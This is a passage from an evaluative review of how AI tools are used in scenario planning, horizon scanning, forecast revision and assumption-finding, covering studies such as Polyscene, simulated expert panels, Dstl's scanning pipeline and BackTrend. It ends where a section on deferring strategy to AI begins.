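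In interviews about the three less developed products, seven specialists saw risks from both sources. They judged about 75% of the AI's risks to be systemic and found the lists broad. Several said it was easier to start from a list than from a blank page. They rejected some risks as too general ("Data breaches happen all the time") or too loosely connected to the product. One asked whether anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion to griefbots.

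The specialists also added 19 risks that the AI had missed. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and the information might never reach a school or the police. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they are attached to, and millions of discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Neither the AI's rated lists nor the lists from the 84 participants contained any environmental risks.

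The interviews are the study's best evidence on coverage. Two specialists found six gaps in a list of 27 risks for the toy in sessions of no more than 90 minutes, and more specialists would presumably have found more gaps.

Fröhling and colleagues also measured how evenly each list was spread over six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal). If *pᵢ* is the share of risks in category *i*, their index is:

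spread = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln 6

The index is 0 if every risk is in one category and 1 if the risks are spread equally across all six. The AI's lists scored from 0.42 to 0.76, and the lists from people without AI help scored from 0.20 to 0.69. The AI scored higher in most comparisons, though laypeople scored higher on the toy (0.50 against 0.42). The index is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether a risk is missing. A list with one trivial risk in each category would get a perfect score.

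### Why "more systemic" does not mean "more accurate"

The AI's clearest advantage was in identifying systemic risks, which it had been instructed to do. The prompt for the third round defined a systemic consequence using the European Union's rules on AI, and the experts judged the risks by a definition from the same rules. The answers also echo the prompt's wording. The prompt mentioned effects on "international markets", and the griefbot list includes market volatility, investor wariness and friction in global trade.

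The prompt also required the model to describe each consequence as if it were certain and already happening, so a list about a product that does not exist includes the claim that trust in AI health platforms "collapses globally". The confident tone came from the prompt, so it is not evidence that the model had grounds for confidence.

Systemic risks are large effects, and large effects at the end of a long chain of events are usually less likely than small ones at the start. Suppose there is a 60% chance that many users come to depend on griefbots. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they see noticeably less of their families, and if that happens, a 10% chance that social cohesion measurably breaks down. The whole chain then has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3% chance of happening. A forecast of only the first step would describe a less systemic risk, but one 20 times as likely.

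The systemic risk can still be useful, since planners may care more about a 3% chance of serious damage to society than about a 60% chance of dependence. But they need to know which kind of risk a scenario describes, and the ratings hardly distinguish the two. Experts gave the consequences of the dying app, which nobody has built, the same average likelihood rating (3.79) as those of the toy. They may have assumed that the product would succeed, or judged how coherent the story was.

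The study shows that a cheap model can quickly produce a long list of large-scale risks that experts find plausible, and that specialists can improve the list. Such a list is useful to a team starting work on an unfamiliar product. The study doesn't show whether the AI or the people had better foresight, because nobody has compared any of the risks in the study with later events.

### How Polyscene builds scenarios

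Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, which is a symbolic planner rather than a language model. An analyst lists the actors, what each one wants, which events can happen and what each event changes. The program then searches for every end state that the actors could reach within a fixed number of events, called the budget, and returns one scenario for each.

The researchers explain it with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, which has five possible events:

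- War breaks out between an ally of the oil importer and its neighbour.
- The importer resupplies its ally, which it can do only during a war.
- The oil cartel imposes an embargo, which it can do only after the resupply and only while it is united.
- The cartel splits.
- The importer's economy grows, which requires the cartel to have split.

With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. The program rejects ten because they contain a war or a cartel split that leads to nothing else. It rejects two more because they don't change the importer's ability to buy oil, which is what the analyst said mattered. In one of the two remaining scenarios, war leads to resupply and then to an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

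Other rules apply to the whole sequence. For example, the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits while its embargo is in force. Every action must also benefit the actor that takes it, either directly or by setting up something else that does. The program uses these rules to apply the practitioners' criteria of consistency and plausibility.

Polyscene does not rank scenarios by likelihood. IBM's earlier Scenario Planning Advisor used experts' likelihood estimates to search for the best explanations of the risks they had observed, then grouped similar explanations. Abdelwahed and colleagues dropped the estimates so that familiar futures would have no advantage. As a result, Polyscene does not help planners decide which scenario to prepare for first.

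The analyst's assumptions matter even more. If the analyst had forgotten to write down that the cartel wants an embargo, the program would have rejected the embargo scenario as unmotivated, without warning. Shell's planners made their most important discovery by asking what producer countries wanted, but in Polyscene somebody has to know the answer before the program starts.

### The replay from January 2021

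To illustrate the method, the researchers set the program's starting point at 1 January 2021 and compared its scenarios with what happened over the next five years. The first case covered possible wars between six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It used 65 types of event from a standard scheme for coding news about international relations. Each pair of countries started as neutral, tense, hostile or at war, based on news reports from the previous week.

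Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible end states. Limited to five events, Polyscene reached eight of them. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight: Iran against Israel, Ukraine or the United States, and Russia against Ukraine or the United States. Three of these pairs later fought. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and the United States and Iran did so in June 2025. None of the other ten pairs fought.

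The stories were less accurate than the list of wars. In the scenario for a war between Iran and the United States alone, Iran masses its forces and strikes first, but the United States actually began the war by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The scenario for Ukraine correctly has Russia massing forces before it attacks, but it has Ukraine appealing to Iran for help against Russia. The program returns the first acceptable story it finds for each end state, so a planner shouldn't give the details much weight.

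The second case concerned manufacturers whose parts or materials travel by four shipping routes. Each scenario ended with the route open or closed, ships diverted or not, and the manufacturer's production running or stopped. For the Suez Canal, the set had three end states:

| End state for the Suez Canal | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| Canal closed, ships diverted | Yes, in March 2021, when the *Ever Given* ran aground |
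| Canal open, ships diverted | Yes, from December 2023, after attacks on ships in the Red Sea |
| Canal closed, ships not diverted | No |

The researchers did not count the first one as a success, because they had used the *Ever Given* blockage to set the program's thresholds. The second was right about the diversion but wrong about the cause. In the scenario, ships divert because something blocks the canal, not because of an attack, and the authorities then clear the blockage.

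The set also missed the outcome that a manufacturer would care about most. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because the diversions had delayed parts and materials. Polyscene's rules allowed production to stop, but only after more than five events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could produce a shutdown, but a budget of seven gave only three end states for Suez, so the chain must be longer than seven events. A model that counts one long delay as a single event will have trouble with delays that last for weeks.

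Other gaps came from what the analysts had left out. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The program didn't include a rail line, so it sent the ships around South America.

### How much credit does a broad set deserve?

Including all three wars sounds impressive, but a set that puts every pair at war would also have included them. One way to judge the result is to ask how often a random list of the same length would do as well. If someone had picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been:

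(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 2.2%

Polyscene did much better than chance, but a fairer comparison is with a simple rule that uses the same information. Based on the news, the program classified seven pairs as tense or hostile at the start of 2021.

| List of possible wars | Pairs on the list | Wars included | Chance that a random list this long includes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 15 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
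| Every pair that was already tense or hostile | 7 | 3 of 3 | 7.7% |
| Pairs at war in Polyscene's scenarios | 5 | 3 of 3 | 2.2% |

All five of Polyscene's pairs were among those seven. The search correctly removed the other two, Russia with Israel and China with the United States. Removing two of the seven at random would have kept all three wars 29% of the time. Most of the success came from knowing which countries were already on bad terms.

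Hindsight also helped, because the researchers chose the six countries after the wars had happened. A team working in 2021 would have had to choose which 15 of the world's roughly 18,000 pairs of countries to model. The researchers guarded against hindsight in other ways, for example by setting the conflict thresholds with news from 2020 and taking the shipping events from older research, but these steps don't correct for the choice of countries.

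The results also depend on what counts as a hit. Two countries counted as at war at the start only if news reports showed at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week, but when the researchers checked the outcomes, a two-day exchange of strikes was enough. Scoring single wars also gives different results from scoring whole end states. Russia and Ukraine were already at war whenever Iran fought Israel or the United States, and no scenario in the set combined the war in Ukraine with a war involving Iran. Of the eight end states, only the one in which Russia and Ukraine alone were at war ever matched the actual situation among the six countries.

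The same approach works for the shipping routes. Three yes-or-no outcomes make eight end states, one of which is no change. Each set included three of the other seven, so a random set would include any particular one 43% of the time. Excluding the *Ever Given*, the researchers identified four end states that occurred across the four routes. The sets included three of them, which is better than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance but based on very few events.

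Adding end states to a set can't reduce its number of hits, so anyone comparing two sets should fix their size in advance or subtract a penalty for each scenario, as in the reward for scenarios sketched earlier. False alarms should count less against a set of scenarios than against a forecast, since planners expect most scenarios not to happen, but each false alarm still takes up managers' time.

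### One model as a panel of experts

Scenario planners often want to know which combinations of trends can exist together, and cross-impact balance is a method for finding them. Experts choose the trends that matter, define a few possible states for each, and score how strongly each state of one trend promotes or hinders each state of another. A computer then looks for combinations in which every trend is in the state that the others support most.

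Here is a small invented example. An expert panel scores the influence of climate policy and public acceptance on the growth of renewable energy.

| Influence | On fast growth | On slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strict climate policy | +2 | −2 |
| Low public acceptance | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

A scenario with strict policy, low acceptance and fast growth is inconsistent, because slow growth has more support. Changing growth to slow fixes that, but policy and acceptance must then pass the same test. In general, if *z* is a scenario and *C* holds the scores, the support for state *l* of trend *j* is:

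support(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(state of trend *i* in *z*, state *l* of trend *j*), summed over all other trends *i*

The scenario is consistent if no trend has a state with more support than the one it is in.

The work grows quickly with the number of trends. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, studied Germany's energy transition up to 2050 using 15 trends with three states each. This required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores and gave over 14 million possible combinations. They had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs instead of assembling a human panel. The simulated experts argued about each item, recorded any dissent and then had to agree.

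The rest of the process was also automated. A program ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, varying the scores at random to reflect the panel's stated confidence and adding occasional shocks. The model then played ten stakeholders, including industry and civil society, who narrowed the results to four candidate pathways and agreed on one. A third simulated panel turned that pathway into numbers such as carbon prices. Readers can check the stated reason for every score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words and are a fuller record than most human panels leave.

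The study measured consistency with the panel's scores. In most simulations Germany was on course for net-zero emissions by 2050, but this result follows from the model's scores for how the trends affect one another. If the model overestimates how much strict policy speeds up construction, the error will affect thousands of simulations. Randomly varying a wrong score shows how sensitive the result is, but can't reveal that the score is wrong. A planner therefore can't treat the share of simulations that reach an outcome as the probability of that outcome.

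The five simulated experts also did not give independent opinions, because all five drew on the same training. Some of their disagreement came from the instructions, which told them to be critical and not to agree too quickly. Using several different models, which Ross and Ross suggest as an option, would help only as far as those models make different mistakes. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Phillip Davidson, who found that AI could mirror and extend the brainstorming of human experts. One would expect a model trained on experts' writing to mirror them, including their blind spots.

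Ross and Ross also acknowledge that a combination can pass the test and still make a poor story, and that the method looks for stable combinations, in which each trend supports the others, so it does not represent a sudden break in how the system works. This may be the most serious drawback for planners who hope that scenarios will prepare them for surprises. Chance also played a large part in the final pathway. Climate policy tightens in 2045 and public acceptance falls in 2050 because of random draws in that simulation, and a reader of the finished narrative could easily mistake these changes for insights.

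### AI in planning workshops

A scenario can be useful without being accurate if it improves its readers' thinking. In *The Time Machine* (2025), Ferrer i Picó and colleagues added generative AI tools to a participatory foresight exercise. According to Fröhling and colleagues, the paper shows that adding these tools can diversify perspectives and stimulate debate.

These benefits are real, and many organisations want them from a workshop. But a lively debate may still end in a bad decision, and people often enjoy a new tool simply because it is new. To attribute the benefits to the AI, researchers need a similar group that spends as long on the same problem without it. They also need to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether participants changed their plans or noticed a risk they had missed.

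The specialists liked the Futures Wheel lists partly because they did not have to start from nothing, but Fröhling and colleagues warn that ready-made suggestions may also narrow people's own brainstorming. In their study, AI help gave people longer lists but did not reliably make the risks more systemic. For the toy, raters judged people's risks to be systemic in 68% of ratings without AI help and 54% with it. The share was higher with help for the griefbot and the same for the dying app. With six people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. A cautious team could have its members write their own lists before looking at the AI's.

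### Ways of rating a set of scenarios

The studies use the same words for different measurements, which makes it easy to credit one with another's results.

| Study | Novelty | Coverage | Consistency | Usefulness | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachek | Not rated | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not checked |
| Fröhling and colleagues | Experts' ratings | Spread over six categories, and gaps that specialists found | Not measured | Experts' ratings, and interviews | Not checked |
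| Abdelwahed and colleagues | Not rated | Every end state within the budget, but only for events in the model | Built into the rules | Not measured | Replay from 2021 |
| Ross and Ross | Not rated | Range of simulated pathways | Calculated from the AI panel's scores | Not measured | Not checked |

Each measure has a typical flaw. Novelty ratings depend on what the rater has already heard, and an absurd scenario can score well. Coverage scores are only as good as the list of possibilities against which the set is compared. Consistency scores favor conventional stories. Usefulness ratings can reflect good writing, and a broad or vague set can score well when compared with later events.

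A stronger test of AI-written scenarios would combine several methods. Researchers could ask an AI system, a team of planners and a team with AI help to each write five scenarios of similar length on the same question. An editor could rewrite them in one style, and the same experts could rate them all, mixed together, without knowing who or what produced each one. Other specialists, who had not seen any of the scenarios, could list the developments a good set should include. The researchers would then seal the sets and a rule for what counts as a match, and compare the scenarios with events after one, three and five years. They should also include a simple baseline, such as a list of the tensions already in the news.

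Even that would not show whether the scenarios lead to better decisions. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign planning teams to work with AI scenarios, human scenarios or none, and compare their plans. None of the four studies in the table did so. One outcome researchers could measure is whether teams keep their options open where the future is most uncertain, since comparing several scenarios in Phadnis and colleagues' workshops was associated with a shift towards more flexible investments.

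## Studies of AI used to find weak signals and question assumptions

To write useful scenarios, a team must first notice what is changing and identify what its current plan assumes. AI systems now help with both tasks. Scanning teams can show how much reading the systems save them, but they rarely know how many important signals the systems miss. There is even less evidence on whether AI finds assumptions that planners have overlooked.

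### The British defence scanning system

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, looks for new science that could create military threats or opportunities. Its analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month, and only about 1% of them, or roughly eight, told them anything they could act on. The Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study for government analysts, describes the pipeline that a Dstl team built to do most of the sorting:

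1. Software collects academic papers and less traditional material from public online sources.
2. Topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they tend to share, sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics.
3. A graph database stores the papers and the connections between them (citations, for example). The program picks out papers with only weak links to the rest, because these may be novel or disruptive.
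4. A filter narrows the set by date and by more than 200 key phrases.
5. Language models assess the documents against a range of criteria, using prompts that the team designed for the purpose.

The pipeline now sorts over 300,000 articles a month, and the analysts' hit rate has risen from 1% to "up to 40%". At 40%, an analyst would read about 20 articles to find eight useful ones, instead of 800. The saving would still be large if the typical rate were somewhat lower.

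Two of the steps could also remove what the analysts are looking for. A paper with few links may be original, but it may also be bad or belong to an obscure field. The key phrases are a bigger worry, because a list of phrases favours developments that somebody has already named.

### Precision and recall

The hit rate is a measure of precision, the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the system selected. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, define the two as:

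precision = relevant documents selected / all documents selected

recall = relevant documents selected / all relevant documents

If Dstl's pipeline passes 500 articles to analysts in a month and 200 prove useful, its hit rate is 40%, but its recall depends on how many useful articles it missed.

| Useful articles among the 300,000 | Found | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 50 | 40% | 80% |
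| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 40% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 40% | 2% |

The analysts would see the same 500 articles in all three cases. Stricter filters could also raise the hit rate, but they would usually lower recall. For a defence agency, missing one important signal could be far worse than reading a few hundred dull articles.

The case study doesn't report any check of the rejected articles, but Dstl could estimate recall by having analysts read a random sample of them. If they read 800, their old monthly workload, and found two useful ones, that would suggest about 750 misses among all the rejected articles, and recall of about 21%. With only two found, though, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 2,700, and recall anywhere from 7% to 69%. A sample of several months' rejected articles would narrow the range.

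Schmidt and colleagues, who work at a British centre that scans for new medical technology, measured recall on finished scans in which an analyst had already labelled every document as relevant or not. Their tool, AIDOC, ranks documents higher if they resemble ones already accepted. In theory, it could save about 65% of the reading while still finding 95% of the relevant documents. But in a live scan, nobody knows when they have reached 95%. With a rule that estimates when it is safe to stop, the saving fell to 20%.

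The results also varied a lot by subject. On 677 funding calls, the basic version of the tool found all five relevant to women's health within the first 39% of the list. On 1,262 news articles about quantum technology, it did hardly better than a random order. The first half of the list contained 53% of the relevant articles, and the last relevant article was 99% of the way through. These figures measure recall against one analyst's decisions, so a signal the analyst missed would count as irrelevant.

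The choice of sources limits the share of weak signals an AI system can find. Canada's defence researchers also use AI to track weak signals, and NRC's *Defence mechanism* quotes one of them saying that their method relies exclusively on peer-reviewed papers. This makes the findings more credible, but it excludes news, patents, social media and similar material, where Schmidt and colleagues expect emerging signals to appear.

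### Signals of infectious disease

Even if an AI system found every weak signal, people would still have to decide what the signals mean. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists interpreting early signals among the main difficulties.

In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) reviewed uses of AI in scanning for disease threats, as part of work for a Brazilian public health project. They divide scanning into five stages: deciding what to look for, identifying possible signals and their sources, monitoring those sources, judging what the signals mean, and reporting to decision-makers. They think AI can contribute to every stage but least to the first, which involves an organisation's goals and values. An odd reading may be a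 data error, and the evidence collected to check it may be just as ambiguous, so they want AI to draw attention to possible threats and experts to assess them.

They also show how a chatbot can give a plausible answer to the wrong question. In April 2024, they asked Microsoft's Copilot what weak signals could give early warning of an outbreak. It listed hospital visits for fever, social media posts, mosquito activity and strange animal behaviour. They then asked for signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak and got nearly the same list, although spread depends more on things like travel, crowding and the population's general health. The chatbot is long out of date and this was a demonstration rather than a test, but a team could easily make the same mistake with a newer one if it only checked whether the answer sounded sensible.

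### Past surprises as test cases

Researchers can measure recall using past events because they know which early signs turned out to matter. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models. They searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for research directions that were rare at first, grew steadily and then rose again in 2024. Two researchers checked the candidates, leaving 66 signals. One was having language models look up documents before they answer.

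Seven AI systems then had to name at least ten early signals for each topic, without using evidence from after 2023. They did this separately for emerging problems and emerging methods. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, included only 18.5% of the reference signals in its top ten answers. One research agent found 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches, and 10.4% with no limit on searching.

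The systems' precision is harder to judge, because a prediction counted as correct only if it named a specific research direction on the reference list. When two people reviewed 100 of the rejected predictions, one judged 57% plausible and the other 49%. The list was clearly incomplete, though a plausible signal didn't necessarily matter later.

In *C-Unseen*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2026) tried a method closer to continuous scanning. They turned the edit history of OpenAI's Wikipedia page into dated facts, grouped by year from 2015 to 2025. A language model summarised each year's main story and picked out facts that conflicted with it. It then checked whether facts from later years continued the same conflict, and raised an alert if they did.

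The researchers scored the alerts against five turning points, including the removal and return of Sam Altman in 2023 and OpenAI's move into defence work. An early sign of that move was OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. A defence contract reportedly worth $200 million followed in June 2025. Under the strictest matching rule, the system warned of 4.2 of the five turning points on average, a year ahead. It raised about 50 alerts per run, of which 16% were correct. That many false alarms is manageable when monitoring one company, but a government watching thousands of organisations would have far too many.

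These tests make past surprises look easier to foresee than they were. BackTrend gave the systems a topic already known to have become important, whereas a scanner in 2019 would have had to pick out language models from everything else in science. Some of the AI models had also been trained on text about what happened next, and the researchers could only instruct them to ignore it. Lairgi and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing the names of companies and people with invented ones. Recall stayed the same, but precision fell from 16% to 12%.

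Hindsight also affected the data. Wikipedia had left out some of the early signs at OpenAI, so Lairgi and colleagues, who already knew which events they were trying to explain, added 16 facts by hand from news reports. Their data contains only 32 early signs, so the added facts could account for up to half of them. A system running in 2019 would have had no one to add the missing facts.

Leaving out the signals that came to nothing distorts a test the most. Suppose there are 1,000 obscure research directions, of which 20 will later matter, and a system flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the others. Tested only on the 20 successes, it finds 18 and looks excellent. In real use, it would also flag 98 directions that go nowhere, so only about 16% of its alerts would be right. In February 1972, Shell's planners had to separate the Saudi oil minister's remark about leaving crude in the ground from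 many other remarks that led to nothing, although it looks like an obvious warning today.

A fairer test would start with everything that looked like a weak signal on a given date, including signals that later faded. Researchers would fix the rule for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes, count false alarms, and include periods in which nothing important happened. BackTrend does not test whether a system can correctly report that there is no signal, because its scores cover only the 30 combinations of topic and signal type that had a signal to find and leave out the 20 that had none.

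### Do models revise their forecasts when news arrives?

A planner who has found a signal must decide how much to change a forecast. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the signal if the event is coming / chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a signal appears that is twice as likely if the event is coming than if it isn't. The forecast should rise only to 9.5%. After three independent signals of that strength, it should reach about 30%. But if the three signals are news stories based on the same press release, it should stay at 9.5%. Several independent weak signals can together justify a large revision, so a forecaster has to keep track of them and notice when they share a source.

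Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. Each model forecast once as of the day the question opened and again after seeing a later headline. The researchers compared the model's revision with the change in Metaculus users' combined forecast over the same period.

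The best model moved in the same direction as the users (up, down or not at all) 35% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the three at random. When the researchers asked only for the direction of the change, without probabilities, the best result rose to 49%. Giving that model the full sequence of news items instead of just the latest lowered the figure to 44%, which is discouraging for scanning because its value comes from adding up many small signs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts too little, though their figures support the second claim better than the first.

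The test may be too harsh on the models. They gave their probabilities as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change from 60% to 63%, while even a tiny change by the users counted as a move. The users may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen headline. The test also rewards agreement with the users rather than accuracy, so a model that noticed something they had all missed would lose points, as it would under reciprocal scoring.

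The models were also very small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. Newer systems handle evidence more systematically. Yuan and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Kevin Murphy that revises a written summary of its beliefs step by step, following Bayes' rule. Similar summaries improved DeepForecaster's forecasts, but AlphaBet's notebook did not help.

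The results for DeepForecaster and AlphaBet measure forecast accuracy and don't show whether each revision was the right size. Researchers could test that directly in a simulated world such as FreeCiv. They could run the game many times from just before an event and many times from just after it, then compare the change in how often the outcome occurs with the change in the model's forecast.

### How planners look for hidden assumptions

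No organisation can follow up every signal. The most important ones threaten things its plan depends on, so planners first need to know what those things are.

Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check to systematically state and question the beliefs behind a judgment. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents such techniques as a response to incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* summarises the steps from a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson. A group lists the assumptions, criticises each one, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and revises the list. The group includes outsiders because people who share an assumption may not see it as one. At Shell, such a group might have classed Saudi Arabia's ability to pump 20 million barrels a day as supported, and its willingness to do so as unsupported.

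The evidence that structured analytic techniques improve analysis is modest. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, though some still left their key assumptions unclear. More careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques, and RAND suggested controlled experiments to test whether the techniques themselves help.

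RAND, a research organisation, developed its own method, assumption-based planning, mainly for the US Army. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. The method has five steps, which Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out in a diagram:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
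2. Find those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could break it.
3. Define signposts, which are signs that an assumption is starting to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

*Assumption-Based Planning*, an online guide to the method of the same name, explains that an assumption is load-bearing if the plan would change significantly were the assumption false. Shell's 1972 refinery budgets relied on producer countries raising their output. That assumption was load-bearing because Shell had no reason to build the refineries without the oil, and vulnerable because some producers already earned more than they could usefully spend. The minister's remark would have been a signpost. Shell could have shaped events by offering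 producers better uses for their income, and hedged by delaying orders for tankers.

Signposts also make automated scanning easier to test. A system can search 300,000 articles for signs that a particular assumption is failing, rather than for anything new. An analyst can then check a sample of the articles for signs the system missed.

### The Unum case

Unum Limited, a British insurer that provides employee benefits, used this kind of reasoning in early 2025 while writing its strategy for 2030. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe the project in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. One of them works at Unum, and two run Oxford foresight programmes that teach the method, so they have an interest in its success.

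In the article, an organisation's "ghost scenario" is the future that its strategy already takes for granted. To find Unum's, the strategy team listed assumptions from strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements, and senior managers confirmed the list. Later in the article, the assumptions come from a survey of the executives and interviews with them, so the team may have used both the documents and the executives' answers. The executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI.

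The team grouped the assumptions into 15 topics and used language models to find sources on them. It asked the models for arguments for and against an assumption, with links to research, then read the original documents instead of trusting the models' accounts of them. At a one-day workshop in February, staff and outside experts received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI would create high-skilled jobs or that it would widely displace workers. They worked out chains of events that could lead to different futures in 2040.

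The scenarios tested two assumptions, which the strategy director selected and senior management approved. One was about whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create new ones, and the other about how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. These were sensible choices because the company's income depends on other companies having employees. A language model turned the ghost scenario and three alternatives into narratives, and the team used AI to generate videos from them before presenting the scenarios in March. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed for the narratives and videos by 40%.

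This is good evidence that AI can speed up the work, but the strategy team identified the hidden assumptions, so it doesn't show that AI can find them. It's also unclear how hidden these assumptions were. Managers had to recognise an assumption before they could confirm it, and by 2025 most executives had heard that AI might displace jobs. The process could have missed a belief so familiar that nobody would mention it in a survey or write it in the minutes. The article doesn't compare the results with those of a team that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the arguments for and against each assumption made the executives think more critically.

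### Tests of whether models find unstated assumptions

The most direct test comes from programming. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studies the choices a language model makes when a request for code leaves something open. If a user asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, the program might assume exactly one such pair exists. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as though it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior.

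The benchmark has 180 tasks and 676 assumptions, although people checked only a subset of 30 tasks. Wu reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of open models scored 0.816. The best score was 0.66 under a stricter rule that required the model to name the same design decision as the reference answer. So models can find many unstated assumptions in short programs. Strategy is much harder, because a company's plan depends on customers, rivals and governments that its documents may hardly mention, while a program contains everything needed to see how it behaves.

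Models often fail to mention assumptions in their own work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting which children would come to harm if nobody intervened. The prompt told them to learn only from past cases without an intervention. That works only if those cases are comparable with the rest once the model accounts for recorded differences, which they are not if, for example, social workers stepped in because of dangers that were not recorded. Among responses that otherwise followed a sound procedure, 2.4% of those from an initial set of models and 21.1% of those from a set of frontier models named at least one key assumption.

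The average combines very different results from different models. On the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other frontier models together did so in 25 of 120. These figures measure only what models mention while doing a task, and models might do much better if asked directly for a list. A planner who uses a model to analyse data should explicitly ask for its assumptions.

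Strategic assumptions are also harder to score than assumptions in code. According to *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), practitioners can state different assumptions behind the same claim, depending on their background and their organisation's constraints. An answer key written by one expert would therefore mark some good answers as wrong.

### How to measure whether an assumption was worth finding

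Researchers could judge an assumption by what it does in the plan instead of by its wording. They would need to check three things.

To check whether a plan relies on a proposed assumption, two judges should separately look for the decision or number that depends on it, without knowing whether a person or a model proposed it. If they can't find the same place in the plan, the assumption is probably too vague to use. This check would remove statements such as "the economy will remain stable", unless somebody can show which part of the plan needs stability and how much.

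To test whether a plan depends on an assumption, planners can change the assumption and work through the consequences. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year in 2026, and a new terminal will pay for itself only if traffic reaches two million by 2045. Traffic would reach 2.1 million at 4% annual growth but only 1.75 million at 3%, so the plan depends on growth staying close to 4%. It doesn't depend on an assumption about the price of paint, because no plausible price would change the decision.

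Software can help where the consequences are harder to calculate. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a language model translates a user's request into a formal rule, and a separate logic program works out which conclusions still hold when an assumption changes. As with Polyscene, the answer can be no better than the rules people put in.

People who see an assumption on a model's list may feel that they knew it all along, so each planner should write a private list of the plan's assumptions before seeing the model's. An assumption would count as missed only if it appears on no planner's list and the planners agree, after seeing it, that the plan relies on it.

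A long list of assumptions may contain few useful discoveries. A model might propose 20 assumptions, of which the plan relies on 12. Perhaps five of those would make the plan fail if they were false, and the planners might have missed only one of the five. Finding that one could still justify the exercise, but a study that asked planners to rate the list would mostly measure their opinion of the other 19.

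A comparison group also matters, because an extra hour of discussion might reveal the same assumption. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to work with a model's list of assumptions and others to spend the same time on a key assumptions check with an outsider. They could measure recall, the share of assumptions found, by writing plans that rest on a known number of unstated assumptions, though these would include only assumptions the researchers had thought of.

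No study described here has made all three checks on assumptions that an AI system found in a real strategic plan. Wu's definition covers something close to the first two, but only for computer programs. At Unum, managers confirmed that they held the assumptions, and the scenarios explored what would happen if two of them failed, but nobody measured how much of the plan would have to change. None of these studies measured whether the people involved had missed the assumptions, although finding missed assumptions is the main reason for a planner to use an AI system.

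## Experiments and arguments on leaving strategy to AI systems

Even if an AI system found every important signal and assumption, planners would still have to decide how far to trust its judgement. Deferring to the system means acting on its judgement without forming or checking one's own. Whether this is wise depends on how well the system judges compared with the people it replaces, and on how relying on it changes their judgement. Recent experiments have tested both, though on much smaller decisions than strategists face.

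### The Kickstarter contest

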